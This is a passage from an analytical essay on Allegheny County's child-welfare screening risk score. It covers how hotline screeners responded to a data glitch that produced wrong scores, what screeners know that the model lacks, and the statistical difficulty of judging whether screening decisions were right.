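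Cheng and Chouldechova had a larger set of 1,494 flagged referrals, but they sorted them by whether the score was wrong, not whether the flag was wrong. When a senior screener handled the referral, staff were about five percentage points less likely to investigate if the score was too high. There was no such drop for other screeners. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it is hard to conclude that even the senior screeners were catching these errors.

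### Errors that did not strike at random

De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that the glitch did not affect referrals at random. They trained two models to predict the size of the error from the other data they had on each referral, and both did much better than guessing. Referrals with wrong scores may therefore have differed from the rest in other ways, so any difference in how screeners treated them was not necessarily a response to the score.

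A query can wrongly return 0 only if the true value is something else, so the glitch could not affect a family with an empty file but could erase many entries for a family with years of records. Two families can have the same assessed score even though one has a much thicker file, because the model uses only some of the available variables and some of its weights are negative. If thick files worry screeners, they would investigate more of the families whose scores were too low, even without considering the score.

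Cheng and Chouldechova's results suggest the same thing. When they controlled only for the shown score, staff were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate if that score was too low. Adjusting for month and supervisor reduced this to 16 points, and adjusting for the details of the referral reduced it to 12. If the errors had been random, these adjustments should hardly have changed the estimate. The remaining 12 points may partly reflect other differences that the data don't record. Cheng and Chouldechova say the glitch is challenging to use as a natural experiment because it wasn't random.

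De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore argue that a difference in treatment can show that screeners were not following the score blindly, but they do not claim that screeners detected the errors. They add that the difference cannot by itself establish automation bias, because the referrals may have differed in risk.

Even this argument has a weakness, because the assessed score can include facts that emerged after the decision. For example, a referral might correctly show a 12, and after staff screen it in, the investigator might find that the person allegedly responsible is the mother's new partner, who has a long record. If the recalculation uses his details, the assessed score might be 16, making the original 12 look like an error. If staff had closed the referral, nobody would have discovered the partner and the score would still be 12.

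In such cases the investigation creates the apparent error. This could make low scores associated with investigations and opened cases even if every screener followed the score shown on the screen. This is an inference from how the county produced the scores, and neither study reported it. The effect is probably modest, because false zeros were the main cause of wrong scores. The researchers had the live and recalculated values of each input, so it should be possible to repeat the analysis using only errors caused by false zeros.

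### A screener who never looks at the score

The main pattern could arise without anyone noticing an error. Suppose, for example, that a screener never opens the score but reads the family's file carefully, and is more likely to investigate the more troubling the file is. Suppose also that the chance of a screen-in happens to be 3% times the assessed score.

This screener never sees the score and so cannot notice an error in it. Among referrals with a shown score of 13 in the data, the screener investigates 39% when 13 is correct. The rate is 54% when the score should have been 18, because the file is more troubling, and 24% when it should have been 8. A researcher who groups these referrals by shown score will find that the screener "overrides" wrong scores in the right direction, and that the decisions match the assessed score better than the shown one.

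Such a screener is not far-fetched. The caseworkers' transcripts that Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman analysed come from meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed each referral before looking at a similar score. The transcripts covered 207 referrals, some of them handled by teams without access to the tool. Only two decisions changed because of a high score, and there was no significant association between scores and decisions. When a score surprised the workers, they usually put it down to the tool's design. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 on the grounds that the family's troubles were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. An Allegheny screener who saw a false 19 could have reasoned in the same way and made a corrective override by accident. (Douglas County's tool was new, however, and its scores did not require any particular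 action.)

Several of the Allegheny findings don't fit a screener who ignores the score entirely:

- **The change at the launch.** This screener would have decided in the same way before and after August 2016. In the 2022 regression, the odds of an investigation for referrals that merited a flag, relative to other referrals, roughly tripled after the launch. The change in the field-screen rule may explain part of this but probably not all.
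- **The weak response to scores that were too high.** In the example, the rate falls by 15 points when the score is five points too high, the same amount by which it rises when the score is five points too low. The real figures were a fall of about 4 and a rise of about 12. Some of this gap could be due to smaller errors on the high side.
- **The mistaken flags.** A screener who never looks at the screen would not respond to a flag, although the evidence that staff did so is thin.

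The excess investigations of referrals with low scores don't fit either. At a given assessed score, the imaginary screener treats right and wrong scores the same, so the 0.530 must come from the differences between referrals described above or from the later recalculation.

A slightly different rule fits better: screeners investigate if either the file or the score is worrying. A score that is too low then does little harm because a worrying file would still lead to an investigation, whereas a score that is too high can lead to one by itself. This would produce the asymmetry without anyone detecting a mistake. It would also fit Douglas County, where both changed decisions went from closing the referral to acting on it. The rule is a conjecture, but it requires less of screeners than being able to tell when a score was wrong.

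Cheng and Chouldechova estimated how closely decisions followed the shown score before and after the county repaired the fault, using referrals about Black or white children and the same controls in both periods. Each extra point on the score was associated with a rise in the chance of a screen-in of 0.6 percentage points before the repair and 1.9 percentage points after it. Perhaps screeners had been discounting a score that often seemed wrong. But a screener who read only the file and ignored the score would produce the same change, because the repaired score matches the file better. By then Version 2 had also added the allegation to the score, which would bring the score closer to decisions in any case.

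The county's records could provide a better test. Screeners rate each referral for risk and safety before they open the score, but neither regression includes those ratings. Researchers could compare them with the final decisions to see how often the score seems to have changed someone's mind.

### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, studied mistaken sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where court staff fill in a worksheet that produces a recommended sentence and the judge is free to reject it. They looked for cases in which the recommendation did not match the facts of the case. These mismatches appear to have been human errors unrelated to what the judge wanted. The effect of a wrong recommendation is therefore easier to isolate than the effect of a wrong score in Allegheny, where the errors depended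 on the family's records.

The recommendations influenced judges in drug and violent crime cases. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly short and discount those that were mistakenly long. This difference did not appear for property and drug offences, which are simpler and more common.

Judges in violent cases thus accepted numbers that were too low and resisted ones that were too high, while Allegheny screeners did roughly the opposite. People may accept a wrong number more readily when it supports the decision they already favor. That is a likelier explanation than skill at spotting errors, which should lead them to catch mistakes in both directions. Hotline staff may fear missing a child in danger more than making a needless visit, and if so, they would more readily accept scores that are too high.

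### A second look at the same records

If screeners did catch many of the errors, they may have relied on the underlying records, which the fault left intact. It corrupted only the figures that went into the model, so screeners could still open Client View and find a jail booking or earlier referral that the live query had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access, and having the time to use it, may have been important.

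They also wondered whether it helped that many screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by dividing 76 screeners into 11 senior ones who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the launch, 16 junior ones who had started after it, and 49 temporary or occasional ones. Among unflagged referrals, a score that was too low raised the chance of a screen-in by 14 or 15 percentage points in every group. Junior screeners' decisions followed the shown score slightly more closely than senior screeners' did, but junior screeners were no worse at compensating for low scores, so this ability did not depend on years of working without the tool.

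The records in Client View are best thought of as duplicate information, because the model was supposed to have them too. Private information, such as the caller's account, would have been missing from the first version of the model even if every query had worked. A screener who notices a missing jail booking is catching a record the software should have retrieved. This is a useful safeguard, but it adds nothing once the software works, and a routine automatic comparison between the live inputs and the stored records might have caught the same errors with less effort.

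The distinction also affects how the county should design the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that if the tool had listed the inputs behind each score, workers might have found the glitch. But they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, in which case a false zero would have misled them through both the score and the list.

Letting screeners override a score that is working properly is justified only if they have information that the score lacks. The glitch provides little evidence of whether they do, because it was a fault in the database queries, and screeners' responses to it mainly show whether they will check the database again.

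## What do screeners know that the score does not?

In July 2021, ten researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, visited Allegheny County's call-screening office to watch staff at work and ask how they used the score. They wrote two papers about it. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff work with the tool. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) uses the interviews to explain why screen-in rates for Black and white children differed less than they would have under the score alone. (This Cheng is Hao-Fei Cheng; the Cheng of Cheng and Chouldechova is Lingwei Cheng.) Because the two papers have the same authors, both describe nine call screeners and four supervisors, and some quotations appear in each, agreement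 between them is not independent confirmation.

Eleven of the 13 staff let the researchers sit with them and thought aloud as they worked, and all 13 gave an interview. In about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews, the researchers saw screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool. They also saw two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. These 21 decisions involving a score are enough to learn what kinds of things staff know, but too few to tell reliably how often that knowledge changes a decision.

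The other main source is the set of transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, that Wildeman and colleagues used to study what teams said about each referral while deciding it.

### What the caller says, and why

Even the later versions of the Allegheny score include the allegation only as a category from a fixed list, such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse" or "Parent/Child Conflict". In one referral that Cheng and colleagues observed, a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The referral fell under the low-risk protocol, but the screener thought the score was too low because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar report before. The screener planned to override the default.

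Details can also matter together. In one case, a friend reported a single mother of four for using drugs and neglecting her children. Some of the children had pressing dental problems, and the county had received a truancy report about the family a month earlier. The score was 11. The screener recommended an investigation, but told the researchers that one or two of these facts alone would not have been enough.

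Screeners also judge why someone is calling. Cheng and colleagues watched one screener review a referral in which a divorced couple had reported each other three times, and no report had proved true. The screener took these to be "retaliation reports". Because earlier referrals raise the score, feuding parents can drive it up without any change in the child's safety. In Douglas County, teams tended to believe health workers and police officers but doubted young children and divorcing adults. A model can learn part of this, and the first Allegheny version did use the type of caller, but it could not detect that a particular father was calling because he had just lost a custody hearing.

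Some screeners also consider race. Five of the nine Allegheny screeners thought that racial bias affected who reports families and what the county's records contain, and they said they allowed for it. One gave the example of a caller who knows little about other cultures and reports a Black family because the parents swear at their children. The screener's test was whether the child was hurt. Two other screeners and three supervisors said they did not consider race. Callers may well report Black families too readily on average, but that is a weaker reason for closing a referral than something the screener has learned about the particular caller.

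### Who is in the child's life, and what has changed

According to Kawakami and colleagues, the tool does not account for how each parent or alleged perpetrator on a referral is related to the child. One screener described a referral whose score seemed high mainly because the father was listed on it. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Nothing else suggested immediate danger, and staff overrode the score. In another referral the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no data on the visit, and staff sent an investigator.

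Screeners repeatedly brought up absent fathers. One recalled a mother who had no history at the agency, but whose referral became an automatic screen-in once staff added the father, because he had children with other people who had long histories there. Another pointed out that a screener may not know, when running the score, that a father last saw his 15-year-old son when the boy was three. So the screener sometimes lacks the same information that the score omits. In Colorado, one team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight. The child was temporarily living with a new step-parent.

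Recent events can make a family more or less dangerous than its past records indicate. A Douglas County team discussed parents whose only relevant record was one charge of driving under the influence. The report suggested that a divorce had since set off problems with alcohol and other substances, which a score based on past records could not reflect. Kawakami and colleagues watched an Allegheny screener set aside a parent's criminal history because the parent had a clean record for the past decade and seemed to have started a new life. GroupLens' 2022 blog post *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* quotes a worker who considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant to the present.

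However, the county's records also contain the date of a conviction, and the first model's time windows let it give less weight to old events. A screener who dismisses a ten-year-old conviction only because it is old is using their own judgment of how much it matters instead of the model's weighting. That weighting has the advantage of being based on thousands of earlier families, though the screener knows more about how the parent lives now.

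Staff may also know that the agency has just investigated a family or that someone is already helping. An Allegheny screener complained that the agency would investigate a family and find the parents were providing properly for their children, then an anonymous caller would repeat the same allegation and the score would be high again. In Douglas County, teams closed four referrals because a social worker was already in contact with the family or someone had sent the parents to a substance abuse counsellor. Colorado's rules let teams address a new concern within an open assessment, so they could close the new referral without ignoring the concern.

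### More information, or a different aim?

Some of these overrides rest on better information about risk, and others on a different idea of what the decision is for. Let $Y$ be the event that a child enters out-of-home placement within two years, $X$ the county's records, and $Z$ what only the screener knows. The placement model estimates $P(Y \mid X)$. The screener's knowledge adds something to that prediction if

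$$P(Y \mid X, Z) \neq P(Y \mid X).$$

A father who has no contact with the child probably meets this condition. But a screener trying to estimate the chance that the child will come to harm in the next few days (call this event $H$) is estimating $P(H \mid X, Z)$. This can be low when $P(Y \mid X)$ is high, even if the screener has no information that the model lacks.

One Allegheny supervisor gave truancy as a case where the score is obviously wrong. A 15- or 16-year-old who misses school may get a high score because of a long history with various programmes, although missing school does not put a teenager in much danger. The supervisor took risk to mean danger, but the score predicts entry into care. It may still be correct, since a teenager with that history may be quite likely to enter care.

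In another referral, a judge had told the agency to look into a family after the child's juvenile probation hearing. The family had many earlier referrals and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The screener predicted a high score, and the score was 20. But the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in investigating and wanted to close the referral. A screener could reach that view without thinking the family was low-risk.

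Kawakami and colleagues found that staff generally based their decisions on immediate safety. Cheng and colleagues report that one screener asked callers, among other things, whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds, and whether the parents had drug or alcohol problems. Four screeners and one supervisor objected to using placement as a measure of abuse or neglect. One objection was that any contact with the agency makes removal more likely, because only the agency can remove a child.

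Some staff accepted in principle that they should also consider long-term risk, as the county wanted, but did not know how to combine it with immediate safety. Others rejected screening on long-term risk altogether. When staff override the score for this second reason, they are disagreeing with the county's policy. More detailed data would not settle that disagreement, and it seems wrong for the answer to depend on which screener takes the call.

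A family can also score high because its long history makes a future placement likely, even though today's call gives the agency no legal grounds to act. In Douglas County, most referrals took more than five minutes to discuss, but teams could quickly close one whose allegations were clearly below the threshold for maltreatment. They did not consider a parent's regular drinking enough to justify an investigation, but driving the child while drunk would have been. Staff in two county agencies told Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) that the tool's predictions did not fit the contents of referrals or the requirements of the law. Their paper, *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, draws on 26 interviews and seven observations, and they checked their findings in focus groups with 39 people.

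Workload can also affect screening decisions. Kawakami and colleagues watched a supervisor close a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare caseworkers the investigation. That decision reflected neither special knowledge of the family nor a different view of risk, but the county's data don't distinguish it from decisions that did.

### Learning the tool's habits

To set a score aside sensibly, a screener needs some idea of what it already includes. Allegheny County publishes long technical reports about the tool, but it told its staff little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Most of the staff Kawakami and colleagues interviewed knew very little about how the tool worked, and one screener asked the interviewer which records it used.

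Staff taught themselves about the model instead. While researching a family, screeners bet with one another on what the score would be. They discussed surprising scores with colleagues, although officially only one screener and one supervisor handle each referral. Some compared the scores they got with and without a particular family member. The table compares some of the beliefs they formed with Kawakami and colleagues' account of the model.

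| Factor | What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier referrals | More referrals raise the score | They do |
| Use of public services | More involvement raises the score | Substance abuse records raised it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and welfare records stopped counting in November 2018 |
| People on the referral | More people raise the score | More parents, victims or alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
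| Age of the alleged victim | Younger children score higher | Largely true |
| Current allegation | Some thought it had little or no effect | Its category has counted since 2018 |

Screeners' guesses about the score were often accurate, but some of their mistakes mattered. One screener said the allegation had no effect on the score, then added allegations of neglect and substance abuse to a truancy case and saw the score rise. A screener who believes the score ignores the allegation may count it twice, once through the score and again when deciding whether to override it. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change in the inputs, which made it hard to learn anything from the score.

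Guessing the score can also help screeners notice errors, since a screener who expects a 15 and gets a 5 has a reason to look again. Kawakami and colleagues believe their observations support the idea that screeners had caught wrong scores by comparing them with what they knew about the family. But the fieldwork took place more than two years after the county fixed the glitch, so the researchers could not watch anyone respond to it. Staff who had worked there since before 2019 had also based some of their expectations on faulty scores.

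Screeners have some influence over the score through the information they enter. One participant knew that the type of allegation affected the score and avoided entering too many allegations when they would raise it unfairly. Kawakami and colleagues note that staff cannot change much without making the record less accurate. Even so, when a screener lowers a score this way and then follows it, the screener has used information the score lacks, and counts of overrides will miss the case.

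### Pressure to agree

Some screeners and supervisors admitted that they had agreed with the tool against their own judgement. Staff felt pressure to limit how often they overrode the high-risk default, which an analytics team discussed at monthly meetings they had attended or heard about. Nobody knew of a fixed limit, but staff felt that they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. A supervisor said that "someone's watching" to make sure most referrals with this default went to an investigator.

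Writing out the reasons for overriding the high-risk default also takes work. The designers wanted this to make people reflect and to gather comments on scores that might be wrong. Staff found it tedious, and any replies they got mostly explained why the score had been right. Some stopped commenting. They also believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before.

One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. During the observation, the same screener saw a high score and changed a recommendation from closing the referral to investigating it, saying "I have to recommend it". The score was below the threshold for the high-risk default. Staff accounts of their own independence are therefore not a reliable guide to how they use the score. Other screeners who described the tool as unimportant may also have underestimated its influence.

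This pressure reduces the value of having a human in the process. A screener who knows that the father is in jail but sends an investigator anyway makes no use of that knowledge. There was also pressure in the other direction. Caseworkers, who never see the score, sometimes complained to a supervisor about investigations that only the score had prompted, and the supervisor could not easily explain why those investigations had been opened.

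All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said the score helped when they were unsure. One screener found it useful for reports of a dirty house, where personal or cultural judgement might influence the decision. But staff generally disregarded scores of about 10 to 14, which they found hard to interpret. If borderline families tend to get scores in this range, the tool helps least with the decisions where staff most want help.

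### Team meetings in Douglas County

Interviews depend on memory and on what people are willing to admit. The Douglas County transcripts record discussions as they happened, although the teams knew that researchers were filming them. The 207 referrals come from 41 meetings that the county recorded during a randomised trial, in which it chose at random which teams could see a score. (It filmed 11 more meetings but did not save them properly.)

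The tool resembled Allegheny's and used 460 variables to predict placement within two years. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of placement, and those who scored 20 had a 35% chance. The model left out the current referral and the parents' criminal records. Staff had three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials.

Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral. They went through the family's history, read the report and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score opened it only after that discussion. This order kept the score from shaping the team's first impression, but it also meant that anyone persuaded by the score had to argue against a position the group had just taken. A team that saw the score at the start might have behaved differently. Allegheny supervisors, unlike these teams, receive the score together with the screener's report.

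When the score matched their view, workers said it made sense and moved on. Wildeman and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with the team. Middling scores frustrated workers. One team that could not decide on a complicated referral opened the score, found an 8, and took it to reflect the team's own uncertainty. A worker on another referral called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children placed at each score, which could have helped workers set a cutoff, but nobody discussed it.

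When a score differed from the team's judgment, workers argued that the tool relied too much on the past, gave too much weight to particular factors such as alcohol, or lacked context. In one suspected neglect case with a score of 19, a worker pointed out that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school, and the team closed the referral.

High scores changed two decisions. The first concerned a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, the team reconsidered the child's lacerations, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. The second concerned a report of sexual abuse, which a team had closed because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, one worker felt uncomfortable, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed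 combining it with the new report. In both cases the score seems to have made workers less willing to leave a doubt unresolved, although it added no information about the incident.

Scores and decisions had no significant association in a logistic regression (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). Each extra point went with about 2% lower odds of an investigation, which is indistinguishable from no change. Given the margin of error, ten extra points could have multiplied the odds by anything from about 0.4 to 1.8.

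The researchers see this as confirmation that scores rarely made teams reconsider. More surprisingly, the Douglas County teams seem to have sorted referrals by something only weakly related to the likelihood of placement. If a team had judged risk in roughly the same way as the model, it should have investigated high-scoring families more often even without opening the score. In Allegheny, before adjustments for other differences, senior screeners' screen-in rate was about 18 percentage points higher when the score was ten points higher. The Douglas County teams may have been responding to the allegation, which their tool left out, or to concerns about immediate safety, or they may have been inconsistent with one another. The regression cannot distinguish these explanations.

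This was also early in the tool's use, and in one county. The model and the format of the meetings have since changed, so teams there may now treat the score differently.

### Screeners who never worked without the tool

If private information and the skill to use it come with practice, experienced screeners should make different decisions from new ones. Cheng and Chouldechova compared senior screeners, who had worked in Allegheny County before the risk score launched, with junior screeners, who had not. Their data covered 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, of which senior screeners handled 41% and junior screeners 34%.

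Senior screeners sent an investigator more often than junior screeners did. After adjustment for the month, the supervisor and the recorded details of the referral, junior screeners' rate was about 8 percentage points lower at a score of 5 and about 4 points lower at a score of 20. The gap narrowed because junior screeners responded more to the score. Each extra point was associated with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in their chance of sending an investigator, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners. Between two otherwise similar referrals scored five points apart, junior screeners' rate would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points more than senior screeners' rate.

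The higher rate among senior screeners could mean that they recognise danger that newer colleagues miss, or that they are too cautious. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes give complex referrals to experienced staff, which might explain the gap even though the average scores of the groups' referrals were almost the same. The county's data do not include a caller's tone of voice or background noise, and Cheng and Chouldechova did not test whose decisions were better. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of years on the job from the effect of having learned the job without a score.

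The people who learned the job before the tool was introduced in August 2016 will all eventually leave. Only four of the nine screeners in the 2021 fieldwork were sure they had ever done the job without it, though three of the four supervisors had. Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies with high turnover to find ways to preserve what experienced staff know. Their figures suggest that replacing senior screeners with junior ones would somewhat reduce the number of investigations but would not make staff follow the score.

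But those junior screeners worked in a crowded office beside people who had learned to read a file without a score, and staff regularly discussed difficult referrals. They may have learned some of their independence that way. Later screeners would not have those colleagues and would have known only an office that monitors how often people override the tool. Nobody has yet published a comparison that shows whether this makes a difference. One inexpensive precaution would be to have new screeners decide some old referrals without a score during training.

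### Sound reasons and rationalisations

A worker's stated reason for an override may be the information that led to the decision, or a defense of a decision already made. The Douglas County transcripts give good reason to suspect the second. Teams looked for weaknesses in the tool only when its score differed from their own judgment, although a score that leaves out the allegation can just as easily match that judgment for the wrong reasons. Some of their explanations were also false, as when workers expected high scores for families in which a parent had a criminal record, which that tool did not use.

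In Allegheny, six screeners and three supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that the tool scored families too high if they were heavily involved in public systems and too low if they had little involvement. Before asking how staff tried to be fair, the researchers had shown them statistics comparing the tool's recommendations with actual decisions by race. Staff were therefore explaining a pattern they had just seen, and would naturally look for a reason that reflected well on them. One supervisor was more modest and said the reduction in the racial gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

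A screener who is wrong about why a score is high can still make the right decision, for example if she is right that the father has no contact with the child. A stated reason is more useful if it is a fact about the family that someone else could check, as with the jailed father, the visiting relative and the child in custody. "The score is only high because of the history" is weaker, since a worker could say it about almost any high-scoring family, and a history of referrals may be a good reason for concern.

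Even a true and relevant fact may not justify an override. The divorced parents who keep reporting each other may be acting out of spite, but their child may still be at risk. To find out how often screeners are right to discount such reports, researchers could group overrides by the reasons supervisors already have to record, then compare later outcomes for families with the same score. Neither the Allegheny fieldwork nor the transcripts include this follow-up. Randomised trials such as Grimon and Mills' *Better Together* (2025) can test whether access to a score changes results overall, but judging a particular kind of reason requires knowing what happened to the families involved. If staff closed the referral, there is no investigator's finding.

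## How can anyone tell whether a screening decision was right?

When staff close a referral, the county usually learns nothing more about the child unless someone calls again. It learns much more when they screen a referral in, but by then the family has been investigated. Any comparison of the two decisions therefore relies on different kinds of evidence about different families.

### Unseen harm and missing outcomes

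Screeners want to protect children from harm, but most harm to children leaves no official record. An estimated 656,000 American children had at least one substantiated maltreatment report in 2019, meaning an investigator found support for the allegation, according to *Implementation of SEEK in a Children's Advocacy Center*. The true number of maltreated children is certainly higher, because this total leaves out children whom nobody reported and children whose only report was closed without an investigation.

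Researchers therefore rely on a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for harm. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses $Y^*$ for the outcome that decision-makers care about and $Y$ for the proxy. At the hotline, $Y^*$ is harm to the child and $Y$ is usually out-of-home placement.

The screening decision can also change the outcome, unlike a weather forecast. A court is unlikely to remove a child whom the agency has never visited, so placement usually follows an investigation. But an investigation can also prevent a placement, for example by getting a parent into addiction treatment.

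Let $T$ be 1 if staff screen a referral in and 0 if they screen it out. Let $Y(0)$ be what happens to the child if they screen the referral out, and $Y(1)$ what happens if they screen it in. Both exist as possibilities for every child, but researchers only ever see

$$Y = T\,Y(1) + (1-T)\,Y(0).$$

The outcome that would have followed the other decision is called the counterfactual. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when a past decision determines which outcomes can be recorded. Guerdan and colleagues give foster care placement after hotline screening as an example.

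### Two explanations for the same numbers

Suppose 200 referrals, each about one child, have the same high score. Staff override the score and close 60 of them. Six of those children (10%) enter placement after someone reports them again. Staff screen in the other 140, and 42 of those children (30%) enter placement.

The placement rate for families the screeners left alone was a third of the rate for families who were investigated. This could be because the screeners recognized which families were safer, or because they had no idea and an investigation itself tripled the chance of placement.

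| | Staff closed the safer cases | Investigation triples placement |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 closed referrals: chance of placement if closed / if investigated | 10% / 10% | 10% / 30% |
| The 140 investigated referrals: chance if closed / if investigated | 30% / 30% | 10% / 30% |
| Placements that researchers see | 6 and 42 | 6 and 42 |
| Placements if staff had closed all 200 | 48 | 20 |
| Placements if staff had investigated all 200 | 48 | 60 |

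The difference between the two placement rates always has two parts:

$$E[Y \mid T{=}1] - E[Y \mid T{=}0] = \underbrace{E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T{=}1]}_{\text{effect of investigating}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid T{=}1] - E[Y(0) \mid T{=}0]}_{\text{difference in risk beforehand}}$$

The 20-point difference in placement rates could come entirely from risk, if staff closed the safer cases, or entirely from the effect of investigation, if it triples placement from 10% to 30%. Any other split that adds up to 20 also fits. For example, perhaps 40% of the investigated children would have entered placement without help. Investigation would then have prevented some placements, and the screeners' choices would be even better than they look.

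Collecting more data of the same kind, even on 200,000 referrals, would make the 10% and 30% figures more precise but no less ambiguous. The figures also cannot show how many of the 54 closed cases without a placement involved unnoticed harm to a child.

### What the available measures record

Researchers have several proxies to choose from, with different weaknesses.

| Measure | Available for closed referrals? | Main weakness |
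|---|---|---|
| Out-of-home placement | Usually only after a later report | Depends on the agency and the court |
| Re-referral | Yes | Records a phone call |
| Substantiation | No | Depends on what an investigator can establish |
| Accepted for service | No | Depends on what the agency decides to offer |
| Hospital visits for injuries | Yes | Misses most neglect and includes accidents |
| Deaths and near-deaths | Yes | Very rare |

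Placement has the advantage of being serious. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, explain that the county chose it partly because such a grave step should depend less on the habits of individual workers. But if an investigation leads to help that keeps a family safely together, the record shows no placement, just as it would for a family who never needed a visit. A researcher who counts every investigation without a placement as a mistake is penalising the best result the agency can achieve. (Such accuracy figures are also fragile: Stapleton and colleagues found that their comparison of staff with the tool changed direction when they used corrected data.)

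Re-referral, meaning a later call about the same child, is attractive to statisticians because it can be recorded whether staff screened the first call in or out. A second call may mean that the child is still in danger, or only that a hostile relative has tried again. The absence of a second call is equally hard to interpret, because the family may have moved or a neighbour may have decided that calling is pointless.

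Substantiation shows whether the investigator thought the caller's claims were true. But true claims can be minor, and an investigator checking a false one may find a different danger. Acceptance for service is closer to what a screener wants to know, which is whether the family needed something from the agency. Neither measure exists for referrals that staff screened out. *Better Together* has the same gap, since investigators' risk ratings in the Colorado trial cover only screened-in children. The glitch studies' figures on opened cases also leave out screened-out referrals.

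Deaths are the outcome that hotline staff most want to prevent, and they are hard to overlook. But they are too rare to use for judging individual screeners, or even a year of decisions. A death after a referral was closed also does not prove that closing it was a mistake, given what staff knew. If screeners correctly judge that 1,000 children each have a one-in-1,000 risk of dying, they should still expect about one death.

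### Do children with high scores have more injuries?

Caseworkers don't write hospital records, so these records allow a partial check on an argument a sceptic could make, that the score predicts only what the agency and the courts will do to certain families. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues made this check in *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (*JAMA Pediatrics*, 2020).

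Researchers linked the records of 47,305 children referred to the county between April 2010 and early May 2016 with their visits to Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, including emergency visits and admissions. All the referrals came before the AFST's launch, so no screener had seen a score for them. The researchers compared children in the model's highest-risk 5% with those in the lowest-risk half.

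| Children with a hospital encounter, per 100 | Highest-risk 5% | Lowest-risk half |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from any cause | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The highest-risk children were about three times as likely to have an injury encounter of any kind and about ten times as likely to have one for abuse. The researchers also looked at cancer, which family circumstances should hardly affect, and found no association with the score. If high-scoring families just used the hospital more, the score might have been associated with cancer too.

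This is the best evidence that the score measures something besides the agency's own behaviour, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about a particular child. Of every 100 children in the highest-risk group, 98 had no recorded abuse injury. The low-risk group is ten times as large. If the groups contained exactly 5% and 50% of the children, each would have included about 47 with an abuse injury, although rounding makes that figure rough. Investigating only the highest-scoring children would therefore miss at least as many of those with abuse injuries as it caught.

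The study also cannot separate risk from the effects of past decisions. Staff had investigated some of these families, and if those investigations protected children, the injury rates understate how dangerous the homes would have been without them. Doctors may also look harder for abuse when they know a family has a history with the agency, which would exaggerate the difference in abuse injuries. The hospital records begin in 2002, so some of the injuries may have happened before the referral, and the model would not have been forecasting those.

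Injury records miss many cases of maltreatment. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse* reports that 70% of the children studied had no documented injury before a doctor diagnosed maltreatment. Using more of the medical record doesn't solve the problem. In *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, models built on insurance claims had only low to moderate accuracy, and some children with no maltreatment diagnosis had medical histories similar to those of diagnosed children. These limits matter a great deal at a hotline where most discretionary reports concern neglect.

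### Estimating the outcome under the other decision

Although nobody can observe the counterfactual, researchers may be able to estimate it from similar families. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) did this with more than 30,000 Allegheny calls in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*. They aimed to estimate $E[Y(0) \mid X]$, the risk for a child with records $X$ if staff close the referral. They used re-referral within six months as the outcome because researchers can generally observe placement only after an investigation, so they cannot use it to measure $Y(0)$.

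An ordinary model is trained on what happened to each family. If investigations reduce re-referrals, it will rate the families the agency helped as low-risk, and its scores may then favor leaving similar families alone. In the researchers' simulated data, 40% of people would have had a bad outcome without help and 4% with it. Since about half received help, only 17% of the population used to train the ordinary model had a bad outcome.

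Coston and colleagues trained their alternative only on closed referrals. To test both models on all referrals, they used a doubly robust estimate. For the average risk if staff closed everything, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{s}_0(X_i) + \frac{1-T_i}{1-\hat{\pi}(X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat{s}_0(X_i)\big)\right].$$

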